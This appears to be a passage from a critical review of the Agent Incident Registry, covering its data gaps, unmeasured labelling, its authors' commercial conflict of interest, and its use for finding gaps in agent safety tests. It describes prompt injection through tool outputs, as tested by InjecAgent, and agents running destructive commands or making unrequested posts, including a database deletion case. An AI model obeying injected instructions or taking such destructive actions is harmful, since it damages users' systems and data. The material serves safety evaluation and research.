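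The facts needed to fill most of these gaps are in company logs, so better coding of news articles won't supply them. Ezell and colleagues make the same argument about agent incidents in general. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. How much this would help AIR depends on whether the companies publish those records or share them only with each other.

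### Who decides the labels

AIR has no measure of agreement between coders, and its two published accounts of labelling differ. Kumar and colleagues write that a curator made or settled the initial labels, and that rules alone supplied the OWASP codes for 175 entries. According to the Agent Incident Registry website, a rule engine classifies the entries and a curator reviews the result. Both accounts could be accurate for different fields, but the difference matters because a reviewer may accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have chosen unprompted.

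The searches were in English, and some events from other countries come from the AIID's English summaries. AIR doesn't record the country or the language of the source, so nobody can use it to measure how much is missing.

The paper's authors also have a commercial interest in the subject, which they disclose. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents. On 4 August 2026, a month before the data cut-off, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company whose name is on the registry. Sahil Agarwal, one of the authors, is Enkrypt AI's co-founder and chief executive. The announcement also claims that Enkrypt AI scanned 25,000 servers that connect agents to outside tools and found vulnerabilities in 73 percent of them. A company that sells protection gains customers when agents look dangerous, and it could influence the registry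 through what its staff search for and how they settle doubtful cases.

The paper shows little sign of exaggeration. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn against using their counts as failure rates, vendor rankings or evidence about autonomy. The website's claims are less careful. It suggests that researchers could use the data to measure trends or to check whether goal hijacking accounts for most real-world incidents. But according to the paper, changes over time reflect the mix of disclosures, and the OWASP codes don't show how common a mechanism is.

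Outsiders can't yet do much to correct for the conflict of interest. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not running at the cut-off. The website reserves all rights and asks people to contact Enkrypt AI before reusing the data, though an open licence is planned. Once that licence is in place, an independent team could code a random sample of entries from the original sources and publish the level of agreement for each field.

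### Using the registry to check safety tests

AIR is meant to help find what safety tests for agents leave out. Its weaknesses as a source of statistics matter less for that purpose, because one well-documented case can be enough to reveal a gap.

Kumar and colleagues tried this on InjecAgent, a 2024 test suite that checks whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return. Its 1,054 test cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. They cover only three of AIR's 12 types of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. All of them involve an attacker, whereas AIR includes 92 safety failures with no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for.

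The gap is real, but for a test of language-model agents it is smaller than 92 cases. The published counts imply that 44 of the 92 involve the physical systems without generative AI, which InjecAgent wasn't designed to cover. In another ten, the system itself didn't act. In the remaining 38, a generative agent did damage, or nearly did, with no attacker involved.

Testing for such failures requires different tasks, in which nobody attacks the agent but its permissions are too broad, the data is in an unexpected state, or a recovery step fails. A test modeled on the PocketOS deletion could give an agent a routine job in a test environment, leave a key to the live database within reach, and check whether the agent uses the key.
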